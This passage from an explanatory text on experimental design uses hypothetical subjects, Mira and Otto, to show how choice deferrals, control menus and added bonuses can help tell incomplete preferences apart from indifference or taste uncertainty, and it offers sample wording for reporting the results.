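Two bookshop vouchers are simpler to judge than a ticket against a restaurant meal, so Mira may make more mistakes on the target pair than on the control, and showing the control more often will not correct for this. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries suggest how large this effect could be. One of their pairs copied another but halved the chance of winning each prize. Under expected utility, and under its usual extension to incomplete preferences, anyone who ranks one of these pairs must rank the other in the same way. Subjects deferred 59 times on the original pair and 192 times on the copy, but only 13 and 19 times on the two pairs in which one lottery was plainly better. The copy had awkward probabilities such as 17.5 per cent and paid half as much on average, and Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that reluctance to make the effort may explain some of the deferrals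 on it. An experimenter should therefore describe the control options at the same length and in as much detail as x and y.

### What the improved pairs add

Mira's other answers also fit badly with indifference. An indifferent subject would take the improved ticket as soon as she noticed the bonus, but Mira deferred all four times she was shown a ticket with €0.50 or €1 added.

Taste uncertainty fits them well. Suppose another subject values the ticket and the voucher equally today, but expects to realise by the end of the session that the ticket is worth either €4 more to her than the voucher or €4 less, with equal chances. If the experimenter adds a bonus of b euros to the ticket, waiting gains her nothing when the ticket turns out better. When it turns out worse, she switches to the voucher and gains 4 − b, as long as b is less than 4. On average, waiting is worth (4 − b)/2 before the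 fee:

| Bonus on the ticket | Average gain from waiting | Decision with a €1 fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2.00 | Defers |
| €0.50 | €1.75 | Defers |
| €1 | €1.50 | Defers |
| €2 | €1.00 | Either |
| €4 or €8 | Nothing | Takes the ticket |

Mira's deferrals on the improved pairs follow this pattern exactly, so they are no better than the target pair for telling taste uncertainty from incompleteness.

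The menus where she must choose may better distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A subject who values both options equally today should take the improved ticket every time, because she can no longer wait to learn more. Mira took the voucher at three of the six showings with a bonus of €2 or less. If the experimenter decided in advance to count those six showings, and assumes that an undecided subject takes the voucher half the time and an uncertain one takes it by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the odds are about 146 to 1 for incompleteness.

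But the 5 per cent figure is hard to defend. The controls only measure how reliably Mira chooses between two vouchers for the same shop, and she may respond less reliably to an extra €1 when comparing a concert with a meal. If an uncertain subject took the voucher by mistake 40 per cent of the time, the odds would drop to 1.1 to 1.

Mira stops deferring, and stops taking the voucher, after the €2 bonus, the middle of the five amounts. In a large field experiment on risk and time preferences, reported in *Decision Imprecision and the Measurement of Preferences in Multiple Price Lists*, Holden (2026) found that people who choose less precisely tend to switch nearer the middle of a list. Mira's €2 might therefore reflect the list more than her preferences. To check, the experimenter could run a second list with bonuses from €2 to €32. If Mira now switched at around €8, we could infer little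 from the €2 about how large an improvement she needs.

### Otto, who fails a control

Otto gives the same answers as Mira on all but one kind of menu. Like her, he defers three times in four on the target pair, once in the 20 near-identical showings, and never when there is an obvious winner. An experimenter who ran only those menus would find the same 526 to 1 ratio in favor of incompleteness over indifference.

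But when Otto sees the ticket alone or the voucher alone, he defers three times out of four. There is nothing to compare on those menus, so a missing ranking cannot be the reason. If a subject who dislikes both options defers half the time, and one who finds them acceptable defers by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the odds are 526 to 1 that Otto dislikes them. That dislike would also explain why he defers on the target pair and why a large enough bonus on the ticket stops him deferring. His good results on the other controls do not count against this explanation, because those menus contain only bookshop vouchers.

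Otto might still have no ranking of the ticket and the voucher, since a person can dislike two things and be unable to say which is worse. But his deferrals aren't evidence that he lacks a ranking. Under the exclusion rule, the experimenter should report him as unclassified instead of counting him as indifferent.

### Wording the verdicts

For Mira, with one deferral in 20 on the near-identical pairs, the data would justify this:

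Mira paid to defer in three of the four showings of the ticket and the voucher, and she passed every control. Assuming that people who lack a ranking defer about half the time, and allowing for uncertainty about her error rate, her deferrals are about 40 times as likely if she lacks a ranking as if she is indifferent. We cannot tell from her deferrals whether she lacks a ranking or has complete preferences but expects to learn more about her tastes. Her forced choices suggest that she lacks a ranking, but only if she would reliably notice a small bonus when comparing unlike goods.

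With five deferrals in 20 on those pairs, it would be:

Mira often deferred when choosing between the ticket and the voucher, but she also deferred on a quarter of the near-identical pairs. The odds for a missing ranking over indifference are about 3.5 to 1, below the threshold of 20 to 1 set in advance, so the test does not settle whether she is indifferent or has no ranking.

For Otto:

> The test is inconclusive for Otto. He deferred when only one option was on offer, so his deferrals when offered both the ticket and the voucher are not evidence of how he ranks them.
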